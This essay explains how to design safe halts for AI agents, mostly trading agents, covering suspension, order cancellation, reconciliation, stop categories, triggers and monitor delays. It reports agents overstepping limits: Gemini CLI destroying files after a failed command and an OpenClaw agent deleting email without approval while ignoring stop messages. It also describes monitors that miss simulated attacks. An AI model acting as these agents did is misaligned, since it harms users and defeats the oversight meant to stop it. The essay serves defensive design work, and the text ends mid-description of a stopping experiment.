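# Safe halt design for AI agents: suspending capability, cancelling orders and reconciling state

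## What a safe halt is and what it must achieve

A safe halt is a procedure that stops an AI agent from acting and brings its unfinished work to a known and tolerable state. An agent here is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It may send emails, change a database, make payments or buy shares. Many of these actions finish some time after the agent starts them, often on computers that the agent's owner does not control. Stopping the agent therefore involves both preventing further actions and finding out what it has already started.

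Trading is the clearest case, because an unfinished trade can lose money by the second. Trading through AI agents is also no longer limited to specialists. The American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated accounts on 27 May, with one product for share trading and another for card purchases. Robinhood advises customers who want to pause trading to disconnect the agent by tapping a button. It also warns, in the disclosures to its *Agentic Trading overview*, that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

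### How an agent changes things outside itself

A language model on its own only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the program around the model, called the harness. It sends the model a request, runs any tools named in the reply, returns the results and repeats until the work is done. The tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* include ones for placing share orders, cancelling orders, and listing orders and holdings. When the model's reply names the order-placing tool, the harness calls it and the order goes to the broker. The order is only text until that call, so a gate, a checkpoint outside the agent that every action must pass before it takes effect, can block an action whatever the model writes.

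A side effect is a change that an action makes outside the agent. Placing an order has a significant side effect, unlike looking up a price. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, uses the commit point to mark when the tool can no longer take the action back on its own, such as when the mail system has the email for delivery or the request that captures the payment has been sent. An action is in flight when the agent has sent it but does not yet know its outcome.

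An order is an instruction to buy or sell, usually with a worst acceptable price. An order that a market has accepted and that can still trade is a working order. A fill is the execution of an order, and it can be partial. If someone orders 200 shares and only 50 are on offer at the order's price, the buyer gets a partial fill of 50, and the order for the other 150 keeps working until a seller appears or someone cancels it. The buyer's position, the amount held or owed at a given moment, is now long 50. Someone who sells borrowed shares owes them back and has a short position. Someone who neither holds nor owes anything is flat.

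Working orders can change a position at any time. For this reason, *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, recommends that limits on position size count working orders as well as current holdings.

### Why ending the process is not enough

Ending an agent's process, so that the computer no longer runs it, stops the agent from choosing new actions but leaves its existing orders in place. A working order is an entry on the market's computers and trades whenever someone meets its price, even if the program that placed it is no longer running. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release contract for employees who test the broker's in-house agent, says that disabling the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel or unwind an order that Robinhood has already received. That contract covers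 a different product from the one with the disconnect button, but working orders probably behave the same way in both.

Some exchanges offer a partial remedy called cancel-on-disconnect, which tries to cancel a trader's working orders when the trader's connection drops. FIA describes it as a best-effort service and recommends that it stay optional, since cancelling can add to risk as well as reduce it. It may also never trigger if an agent trades through a broker, because the broker's connection to the exchange can stay up after the agent goes offline. Brokers typically do not pass the cancellation on, so the customer has to contact the broker and ask for it.

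Requests already sent will also still go through. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, lists six places where someone could interrupt an agentic system, including the model itself, the connections to its tools, the servers and the power supply. Interrupting the system at any of them does not stop or reverse effects that have already left it. As Perez writes, "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." Cutting the power may also damage the logs that people would need to work out what happened.

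The agent may also have started other agents, called sub-agents, to do some of its work. A sub-agent can run in another process with its own credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give access to an account). *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore pairs the ability to stop an agent with reliable tracking of every sub-process it has started or delegated.

If the process ends after sending an order but before reading the reply, it loses whatever it held in memory about that order. Joshi recommends logging each side effect before it runs so that a trace of the attempt survives a crash, but that trace does not include the result.

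### Pause, graceful stop, immediate stop, safe halt

"Stop" can mean several things. One is a pause, which suspends the agent so that it can resume later from the same point. The trade publication TechTarget calls this a soft pause or quarantine. It is suitable when someone can quickly settle the doubt that prompted it. However, working orders stay active and prices keep moving while the agent is paused.

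A graceful stop gives the agent notice and lets it wind up its own work. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agent safety, a well-behaved agent stops making changes, holds or cancels queued operations, saves a checkpoint, reports that it has paused and waits for explicit clearance. This behaviour makes any halt easier, but a graceful stop relies on the agent, which may be the component that has gone wrong.

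Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on a user's computer, tried to create a folder and failed. The agent continued as if the command had succeeded and moved the user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When asked to undo this, it looked for files in a place that had never existed. This is a single anecdote from a post that the user later deleted, but it illustrates how the error that causes damage can also spoil the repair. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need systems outside the agent.

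An immediate stop ends the agent's process, revokes its credentials, or both. It is fast and doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it leaves behind everything described above.

A safe halt begins like an immediate stop. A separate program or a person, with independent access to the broker and other outside systems, then does the cleanup that a graceful stop would have left to the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility similarly. It places shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop and makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects. However, nobody can revert a completed purchase, so the holder can only sell the asset at whatever price the market then offers.

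The trading industry's kill switch does part of what a safe halt must do. FIA defines it as a control that immediately disables a participant's trading, typically by blocking new orders and cancelling all working ones. The handbook of the FCA, the British financial regulator, lists these two actions as separate powers in its rules for trading venues. Article 12 in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, requires investment firms to be able to cancel immediately any or all unexecuted orders on every venue, and to identify the algorithm responsible for each order.

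In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, accepts a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that one decision leads to immediate withdrawal. Article 12 covers cancelling orders, but not what the firm now holds, whether its records are right, or what happened to a payment that the same agent sent a moment earlier.

### The four goals

A safe halt must prevent new side effects, establish the outcome of every in-flight action, make records match the outside world, and leave only as much exposure as the owner can tolerate.

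The goal of "no new side effects" is harder to meet than it sounds. Khan's strict version requires that no further effect of a run occur after the person who cancelled it has seen the stop take hold. Khan found that none of six widely used agent frameworks kept the full set of such guarantees. Even a perfect gate cannot stop an action that passed through it just before the halt, so such actions fall under the second goal.

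A safe halt requires that the people in charge can establish what happened to an order, even if the outcome is not a good one. The order may never have arrived, or the market may have rejected it, filled it completely, or cancelled it after filling part. The agent's own software is an unreliable source for this. Among the faults that Joshi lists is a harness that reports a read as "not run" when it had run. For an order, the evidence has to come from the market or the broker. The best form is a confirmed cancellation, in which the market states that the order can no longer trade and gives the final quantity filled.

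The third goal requires reconciliation, which means comparing the agent's records with those of the broker, market or other outside system and explaining every difference. If the agent restarts with records that omit a completed purchase, it will probably buy the same shares again.

Exposure is what the owner could still lose on whatever is left, for instance if the price of a holding falls. The fourth goal is a tolerable amount of exposure, which need not be zero, because selling everything at once can cost more than waiting. Somebody has to set that amount before the halt. The EU's AI Act requires that certain high-risk systems can "halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that it never defines the term. Designers of machines and vehicles have had to define it for their own equipment, as the next section describes.

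The first goal restricts only the agent, so the person or program running the halt may still trade, through separate access and within narrow limits. Without this distinction, the first and fourth goals could conflict, because reducing an exposure usually takes another trade, and a trade is a side effect. FIA similarly notes that a kill switch may let risk-reducing orders through while it blocks the rest.

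### The sequence

The steps run in a fixed order, and each has a reason for its place.

1. **Trigger.** A person or an automatic check orders the halt; nothing else can start until one of them does.
2. **Suspend.** The agent loses its power to act before anyone cancels its orders, or it could replace them as fast as they disappear.
3. **Cancel and confirm.** Working orders can trade at any moment, so they have to go before anyone counts what the agent holds.
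4. **Measure partial fills.** The quantities are final only once the orders can no longer trade.
5. **Reconcile.** Comparison with outside records catches errors in the count before anyone acts on it.
6. **Decide what to do with the remainder.** Keeping, hedging or selling a position requires knowing its size and direction.
7. **Hand over to a person.** Someone with authority takes charge of a settled account and alone decides whether the agent may restart.

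Logging runs throughout, since the halt itself may destroy the memory from which anyone could write the record later.

"Confirm" in the third step matters because a cancellation is a request that can arrive too late or wait in a queue. According to Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order*, if trading in a stock stops after a fractional-share order has gone to the market but before it has executed, the customer cannot cancel the order, and it executes when trading resumes.

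The sequence prioritizes accurate information over speed, so the position stays open while the middle steps run and may be losing money. In a fast market with a large position, someone could reasonably want to hedge on an estimate before the last confirmation arrives, but a wrong estimate could make the position worse.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts with no positions and is building a hedged pair in two shares, X and Y, whose prices tend to move together. It buys X and sells an equal value of borrowed Y, so a general market move brings a gain on one side and a similar loss on the other. (Robinhood's share-trading product for agents allowed them only to buy shares and sell what they held, so this agent uses a broker that permits short selling.) The agent is halted partway through.

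| Item | What the agent did | What its records show at the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Order A | Sent an order to buy 1,000 X at $50 | 400 filled |
| Order B | Sent an order to sell 2,500 Y at $20 | No fills |
| Order C | Sent an order to buy 500 more X at $50 | Sent 20 milliseconds earlier, no acknowledgement |
| Payment | Sent $5,000 | In flight, no result |
| Sub-agent | Gave it part of the work | Holds its own credentials |

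Orders A and B are worth $50,000 each, so the pair would balance if both filled completely. Order C would add another $25,000 of X, with no matching sale of Y.

The right-hand column contains only what had reached the agent before the halt. "No fills" for order B means that no report of a fill had arrived, but some of the order may already have traded. Order C could have been lost in transit, rejected or filled, or it could still be working. The $5,000 may already have left the account, so resending it as a precaution could pay the recipient twice. Revoking the main agent's credentials does not revoke the sub-agent's own.

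## Choosing a safe state: principles from machines and vehicles

Every halt leaves the agent's account in some condition, which somebody has to choose beforehand. A safe state is the condition in which the system does the least harm if left alone for a while. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, requires a stop button or a similar procedure that "allows the system to come to ...". This requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Trading shares for the agent's owner is not on the list, so Article 14 probably does not bind a trading agent.

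Engineers of machines and vehicles choose a safe state mostly by what happens to the thing once it stops.

### Fail-safe, fail-operational and fail-open

A fail-safe design goes into a harmless state when part of it breaks. On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off. If a hose bursts or a carriage comes loose, the pressure drops and the brakes go on, even if nobody has noticed the fault.

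An airliner cannot stop safely in mid-air, so its designers make it fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a failure. It has at least two engines with separate controls and fuel feeds, and if one fails, it can reach an airport on the rest. This requires a lot of duplicated equipment. For an agent, the equivalent would be a simpler standby program that takes over the essential part of the job.

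A fail-open design lets things through when it fails. Some electric door locks release when the power goes off so that people can get out of a burning building, but a bank would want its vault door to stay locked. Neither lock protects against the other's hazard, so a designer cannot call a state safe without naming the harm it is meant to prevent.

Software engineers also use "fail open" and "fail closed" to describe gates that check requests. A gate that fails open lets requests through when it cannot check them, and one that fails closed refuses them. An agent's gate should fail closed for new orders. But if it also refuses cancellations, a fault in the gate leaves the agent unable to cancel its working orders in the market, so cancellations need a route that stays open.

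### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. *Stop Categories*, a page by the robot maker Universal Robots, describes how they apply to a robot arm. Each way of stopping has a fairly close counterpart in software.

| Category | In a machine | In a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Revoke the agent's credentials or close the gate, without notice |
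| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Block new work, settle or cancel what is open, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Pause the agent and leave its credentials valid |

"Power" here means power to the actuators, the parts that move the machine, according to the equipment maker Schneider Electric's definition of category 0. The control computer can stay on. An agent's equivalent of actuator power is its access to tools and accounts, so revoking that access matches category 0 better than ending the agent's process. Ending the process is more like switching off the control computer, which may leave the motors running.

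A Category 0 stop is uncontrolled, so it may not be the safest choice. The sensor maker Leuze gives the example of a vertical axis without a brake, which can drop under gravity even after someone has safely shut off the compressed air. Similarly, an agent stopped this way loses control of its working orders, and what happens to them then depends on the market.

A category 1 stop makes the weight safe before cutting the power. If the agent itself controls this stop, it is the graceful stop described earlier, and the agent's credentials should at least be revoked at a deadline, whether or not it has finished. A safe halt cuts off the agent immediately, as in a category 0 stop, and winds down the account in a controlled way, as in a category 1 stop.

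Category 2 is an ordinary pause. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, reserves it for changes of operating mode and rules it out for a shutdown in danger. The same restriction makes sense for agents. An owner can pause an agent to change a setting, but should not leave it with live credentials if they suspect it has gone wrong.

### Emergency-stop rules

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers the emergency stop function, most familiar as the red mushroom-shaped button. Several of its rules apply to agents almost unchanged.

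- A single human action starts the stop, and the stop overrides all other functions in every operating mode.
- The stop latches. It stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command works in the meantime.
- Resetting the stop does not restart the machine. Starting again takes a separate command.
- The stop must not create additional hazards or need any further intervention to finish the job.

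Many servers routinely run supervisor programs that restart crashed processes. For an agent, the latch means that these programs must not be able to restart it after a halt. Separating reset from restart gives someone time to check the account in between, which matters for the restart procedure described later.

An emergency stop overrides other functions, but it must not impair protective ones such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. ISO also notes that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnetic chuck, which holds a piece of metal in place during machining. If the magnet lost power while the piece was spinning, the piece could fly off. Similarly, an agent's account can contain a stop-loss order, which sells a holding if its price falls to a set level. A halt that cancels every order removes this protection along with the risky orders, so the designer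 should decide beforehand whether to keep stop-loss orders.

The standard also requires that a person can press the button without first working out what will happen, so the designer has to work that out in advance. Someone who sees an agent misbehaving should not have to wonder whether stopping it will leave a hedge half-finished. If they do, they will hesitate, and the delay may do more harm than the unfinished hedge.

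Under the standard, an emergency stop also complements other safeguards and cannot replace them. The standard does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, so its drafters evidently accepted that such machines exist.

### Keeping the stop independent

A stop function is little use if it fails together with the system it is supposed to stop. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, builders of a system that performs both ordinary and safety functions must treat all of it as safety-related unless they can show that the functions are independent. This means showing that a failure in the ordinary part cannot cause a dangerous failure in the safety part.

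Treating an entire AI agent as safety-related is unworkable. The standard's most demanding level, for functions in continuous use, allows on average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of operation, and nobody can demonstrate anything like that for a language model. So the halt has to be separate from the rest of the agent and small enough for people to test thoroughly.

A halt program needs more than its own code and process, because an outage in a login service, cloud account or network connection that it shares with the agent would disable both. Similarly, a monitor built on the same model as the agent may well misread a situation in the same way. A designer can check for these shared weaknesses by listing everything the halt needs to work and crossing out whatever the agent could break or use up.

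### The minimal risk condition

Factory machines can usually stop safely in place, but cars often cannot. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the definition requires only a "stable stopped" condition to reduce the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

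UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, describes how the car reaches a safe state. When the system can no longer cope, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre": it turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from 60 km/h, the top speed under the original version of the regulation, takes about four seconds and 35 metres. The system then switches itself off, and a latch much like the one on a factory machine keeps it off until the driver restarts the engine.

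The original version of the regulation kept the car in its lane throughout, so a successful manoeuvre could end with a stationary car on a motorway. Later amendments allow the car to change lanes to find a better place to stop. Both choices have risks, since stopping in the lane leaves an obstacle, and changing lanes requires the car to detect what is around it.

### A pull-over that made an injury worse

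On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her at about 19 miles per hour and braked to a stop in under two seconds, with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise (2024) filed the engineering firm Exponent's report on the crash with California's utilities regulator. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault behind the crash. Cruise had designed the car to either make an emergency stop and stay put or pull over into the outermost lane after hitting someone, depending on how and where the impact happened. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors had a clear view of only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car instead of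 in front, so it chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong.

A much cruder check ended the dragging. The person under the car had caused one wheel to turn a different distance from the others, and this mismatch triggered a stop, although the software still had not identified the problem. Koopman notes that without this check the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

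Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 to 100 million miles of driving, and says that with updated software the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise has since closed, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

On its own, the crash seems to support simply stopping. The car left a tolerable state for a supposedly better one, relying on a picture of its surroundings that the collision had just made unreliable. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for remote staff, who connected within five seconds, by which time the car was already moving. But Koopman also suggests that the designers might have been keen to clear the road because Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

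An agent can make the same mistake. Suppose a fault in its records triggers a halt, and the halt procedure then sells whatever holdings those records show. The sale relies on information that the fault has put in doubt, even though selling looks safe.

### Cars that stopped and blocked the streets

Stopping can also be hazardous. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled its software in August 2024 because its vehicles could brake unexpectedly when other vehicles were following closely.

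On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights in those areas went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped in the road. Fortune (2025) reported that some halted at the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them.

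*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited in the road. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

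It is sensible for one car to wait half a minute for staff to confirm its decision, since this inconveniences hardly anyone, but hundreds of cars were relying on the same pool of staff for the same reason at the same time. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively and request confirmation less often.

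How much harm this did is disputed. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing the following March, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (2026). Both statements can be true, because one car could account for several stoppages and most stoppages need not have blocked an emergency vehicle.

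The recovery arrangements failed, though. City dispatchers trying to get the cars moved called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The surge in requests from the cars had delayed the hotline as well, according to a summary of the hearing by the county transport authority, SFCTA.

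In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the jams show why the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that a stopped car must meet. Without one, a car stopped in an intersection can arguably count as having reached that condition. The term "safe state" can be abused in the same way, because if it just means whatever state the agent is in after we stop it, every halt succeeds by definition.

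In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company restricted freeway driving each time, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after further incidents. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them.

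This shows that a halt can cover one capability and leave the rest running, though it offers little guidance on how to stop a moving car. Someone whose agent keeps mishandling options could withdraw its permission to trade them and let it keep trading shares, provided the fault is confined to options. The November ban is a reason to be careful about assuming that, since Waymo had already identified a cause and fixed it once.

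### A method for choosing an agent's safe state

The usual safe-state options for a trading agent are to freeze it and leave its orders alone, cancel its orders and hold what it owns, sell everything, or hand over to a simpler program. A designer can compare them by working through three steps for each.

1. List what continues without the agent.
2. Estimate how fast harm grows in that state, and for how long the state will realistically last.
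3. Work out what happens if many copies of the agent halt together.

In the worked example, the agent's records show 400 X, worth $20,000. Orders A and C, to buy X at $50, could bring the total to $75,000. Order B, to sell Y at $20, was supposed to offset most of this.

Now suppose the halt freezes the agent but leaves the orders open, and both shares then fall by 5%. Holders of X will readily sell at $50, so orders A and C fill, but order B does not because nobody will pay $20 for Y any more. The account ends up with $75,000 of X and no hedge, and has lost $3,750. If the halt had cancelled all three orders before the fall, with no further fills in the meantime, the loss would have been $1,000.

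The freeze is not an option for this agent because the exposure grows just when the market moves against it. Whether to keep or sell the 400 shares afterwards is a separate decision, which depends on the cost of trading and on how sure anyone is of that count.

How harm grows during a halt depends on the agent's task. An agent that drafts replies to customers can stay off for an afternoon with little harm. An agent that has to pay a supplier by 4 p.m. can be off at 3 p.m. without harm, but may do a lot if it is still off at 5 p.m. For a position left open, a common rule of thumb is that the typical price move grows with the square root of time, so waiting four times as long roughly doubles it. The designer needs a rough idea of how the harm will grow and a realistic estimate of how long a person will take to arrive.

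The third step matters most for that guess. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of an agent and has ten people who can deal with halted accounts, each of which takes one person ten minutes. If one copy halts, its account waits a few minutes. If a faulty update halts all of them, the last account waits almost 17 hours. A state that is tolerable for ten minutes may not be tolerable overnight. The firm could hire more people, but it would probably do better to choose a state that needs less attention and to keep a separate phone line for the broker.

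Copies can also harm each other through the market. If the safe state is "sell everything" and each of the 1,000 copies holds 400 shares of X, 400,000 shares worth $20 million go on sale at once. Each copy will get a lower price than the designer assumed when testing one copy alone. Staggering the sales would help, though it means holding the shares for longer.

The Cruise crash suggests that an agent's account should also be able to reach its safe state when the agent's picture of the world is wrong. Cancelling orders is well suited to this, because the broker can cancel everything on its own list without relying on the agent's records. Selling is riskier because the size of the sale depends on those records. If they show 400 shares and the account holds 1,000, the sale leaves 600 behind, and in the opposite case it leaves the account owing 600. For most trading agents, the sensible default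 is therefore probably to cancel orders and hold the position until someone has checked it, unless the position can lose money so quickly that even a rough sale is better than waiting.

A system may need more than one safe state, because the best one available depends on what still works. Cruise ranked its cars' faults in five levels, and its filing sets out a different response for each. A car with a minor fault finished its shift, one with a more serious fault pulled over, and one that had completely lost its main driving system stopped in its lane. An agent's designer can plan a similar set of responses. While the connection to the broker works, the halt program cancels the orders and waits for confirmation. If the broker does not answer, the program keeps the agent blocked and a person telephones the broker. If the halt program has failed, the only protection left is whatever limits the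 broker enforces on its own, which someone must set up before the agent starts trading.

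## Triggering a halt and making the agent stop

A person or an automatic check can trigger a halt, and any trigger will sometimes go off by mistake. A false halt can mean a missed trade, a half-finished hedge or an hour spent checking the account. Suppose a false halt costs C, letting a real fault continue costs H more than stopping it, and p is the chance that the fault is real. The expected cost is p × H for carrying on and (1 − p) × C for halting, so halting is cheaper whenever p is greater than C / (C + H). If C is $200 and H is $5,000, the owner should halt whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 4%.

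That is a reason to make triggers sensitive, but only up to a point. Staff who deal with three false halts a day will start raising the limits or switching the checks off, and the calculation for a single halt doesn't include that effect.

### What can start a halt

A person can notice faults that nobody thought to write a check for, such as an agent that stays within every limit while buying shares in the wrong company. But someone has to be watching and willing to act. Perez describes an escalator accident in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A button that anyone can press can also be pressed for no reason, and stopping an escalator can injure the people on it. With an agent, a mistaken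 halt usually leaves a job unfinished, which may be worse than finishing it if the job was a hedge.

A fixed limit halts the agent when a number such as money lost, orders per minute, total spending or steps taken passes a threshold. Joshi's harness, for example, ends a run after about 100 steps. A limit works even if nobody understands the cause of the trouble, but it depends on an accurate count. Joshi lists a fault in which one path through the program skips the step counter, so the run never reaches its limit. A loss limit can also fail if the agent's records are wrong. In the worked example, the agent's records show 400 shares of X bought at $50, so a $500 limit should trip when the price falls by 2.5%. If the rest of order A has filled without appearing in those records, the account holds 1,000 shares and has already lost $1,250 by then. The limit should therefore use the broker's figures.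 Limits tend to cause false halts in busy markets, when the agent has good reason to trade a lot and an unfinished hedge is most exposed.

Stale or contradictory data is a reason to halt even if the agent has done nothing wrong. A check can compare the latest price's time stamp with the clock, one price feed with another, or the agent's count of its shares with the broker's. Comparing two sources will miss an error they share, as when both feeds come from the same supplier, and checking time stamps will miss a broken feed that keeps sending an old price with a new time stamp. Some shares go for minutes without trading, so a strict age limit will repeatedly halt an agent that deals in them, and the owner will lose trades that would have been fine.

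A heartbeat is a short message that the agent's program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A separate watchdog program halts the agent when several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive. With a heartbeat every 5 seconds and a limit of three missed, the watchdog reacts 10 to 15 seconds after a crash. It catches crashes, freezes and broken connections, but not an agent that is running smoothly and doing the wrong thing. It can also miss a freeze if the heartbeats come from a part of the program that is still running. A brief network fault can trigger an unnecessary halt, which leaves the agent's work half-done until somebody checks it.

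In some software, the heartbeat also delivers cancellations to a running task. Khan tested this on Temporal, a system for running long jobs. A task without heartbeats completed its action after the cancellation had already taken effect on the caller's side. When the same task sent heartbeats, it received the cancellation and did not perform the action.

Permission that expires makes stopping the default. The gate lets the agent act for, say, 30 seconds, and a separate controller has to keep renewing the permission. If the controller crashes or the network fails, the permission runs out and the agent stops. This is fail-safe, like a train's air brakes, and needs only the gate and its clock, whereas a watchdog has to be working to stop anything.

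The weak point is the renewal, because a controller that renews without checking anything gives very little protection, and gives none if the agent can operate it. The agent can also keep acting for up to 30 seconds after the last renewal. False halts can be the most damaging here, because one failed controller stops every agent that depends on it. Renewing every 10 seconds at least prevents a single lost message from causing a halt.

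These triggers miss different problems, so an agent handling real money probably needs several. A stop button, a spending limit that the broker enforces, and an expiring permission would be a reasonable minimum.

### The delay budget

Whatever starts the halt, the agent keeps acting until it takes hold. A rough count of the damage is:

**effects after onset = action rate × (detection delay + decision delay + propagation delay) + actions in flight**

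Detection delay runs from the start of the fault until the trigger goes off. Decision delay runs from the trigger until a person or program orders the halt, and propagation delay runs from the order until the gate closes. Actions in flight when the gate closes have already passed it.

In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, produced about 4 million executions in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 a second. The table applies this rate to three ways of starting a halt, using illustrative delays, and compares it with an agent that trades once every five seconds.

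| How the halt starts | Detection + decision + propagation | Trades at Knight's rate | Trades at one every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | 1 + 0 + 0.5 seconds | about 2,200 | 0 or 1 |
| Person watching a screen | 60 + 60 + 10 seconds | about 192,000 | 26 |
| Alarm with 30 minutes for review | 10 + 1,800 + 10 seconds | about 2.7 million | 364 |

If each order takes a tenth of a second to reach the market and trade, about 148 orders are also in flight at Knight's rate, while the slower agent usually has none.

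The review time in the last row comes from OpenAI. An AI monitor there reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a good default because staff must halt the activity if they are still unsure. But half an hour could ruin a firm trading as fast as Knight did, so it would need a much shorter deadline.

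Detection delay is the hardest to estimate in advance. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026. Anthropic got less encouraging results with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. If the monitor never catches an attack, the detection delay has no upper bound, and the damage stops only at a limit that doesn't depend on detection, such as a spending cap.

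The formula also gives the longest delay an owner can allow, which is the number of tolerable effects minus the actions in flight, divided by the action rate. If the owner can tolerate 20 stray orders from an agent that sends 2 a second and typically has 4 in flight, the longest allowable delay is 8 seconds. Hardly anyone can notice a fault, decide and act in that time, so either the halt has to be automatic or the agent has to be slower. Slowing the agent is often easier. If the gate allows one order every 10 seconds, with at most one in flight, the allowable delay grows to just over three minutes.

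This calculation should use the highest rate the gate allows, because a faulty agent may speed up or start sub-agents. It should also count effects rather than tool calls, since a single call can delete a whole folder of email.

### Asking an agent to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of an agent that was tidying her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate a user's computer and accounts. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshots. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting anyway. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

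Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary to stay within the model's limit. The summary left out her instruction to wait. Compaction can remove a rule that exists only as text in the conversation, but a gate requiring approval for deletions would still have blocked them.

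OpenClaw did have a working stop command. PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue on X saying that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. She had never sent it on its own. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), a test release just afterwards added "stop openclaw", "please stop", "do not do that" and several other phrases, along with stop words in other languages. The program still accepts only messages that consist entirely of a stop phrase, presumably so that an email about a bus stop doesn't halt the agent. That is a sensible way to avoid false halts, but a frightened person should not have to guess the right wording. A button would avoid the problem, provided it works from a phone.

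The story rests on Yue's own account and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that it wasn't real. Accounts of the damage also differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails. The lesson about the stop messages depends only on the screenshots, so none of this changes it.

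Experiments give a better idea of how often a request works. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposed the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text that a server can use to ask an AI agent to stay away or to stop. In the main test of stopping, published in June 2026, an agent logged in to a server to check its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes and write a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands.

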